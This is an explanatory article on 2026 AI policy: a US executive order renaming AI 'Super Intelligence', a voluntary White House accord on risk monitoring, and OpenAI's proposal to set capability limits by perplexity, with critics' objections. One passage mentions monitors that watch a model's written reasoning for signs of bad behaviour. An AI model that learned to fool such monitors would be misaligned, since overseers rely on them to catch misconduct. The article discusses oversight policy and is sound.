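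A US executive order has made the terms harder to follow. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the September 29 order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, which covers roughly any machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. A spam filter could therefore count as a Super Intelligence under the order, though it falls far short of Bostrom's definition. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute.

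On the same day, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a single method of testing. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whether or not those models are superintelligent.

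In November, OpenAI proposed measuring something more basic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

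−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

Lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its own internal code. The last column converts each one into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token:

| Model or event | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
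|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.8 | Above about 45% |
| A model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. One milestone for crossing them could be a replacement for today's monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning. The range in the last row is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit, and Exame reports that he doesn't know which abilities would appear in that range.

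Developers can measure perplexity without deciding which human a model resembles or which jobs count. It could also warn them before anyone has thought to test for a particular dangerous ability. But a perplexity score doesn't show what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

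Perplexity also misses improvements that come after a model's initial training, such as learning to reason step by step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During part of that time, OpenAI's models went from 27% to 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of OpenAI's measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible because OpenAI had little suitable test data.

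Comparing companies would be even harder, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection. But Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits on the pace of AI, and Mowshowitz thinks changes within one company's models would be useful even if they couldn't be compared across companies. Pachocki hasn't proposed a number for the first limit, and according to The Vanguard USA, neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the idea.
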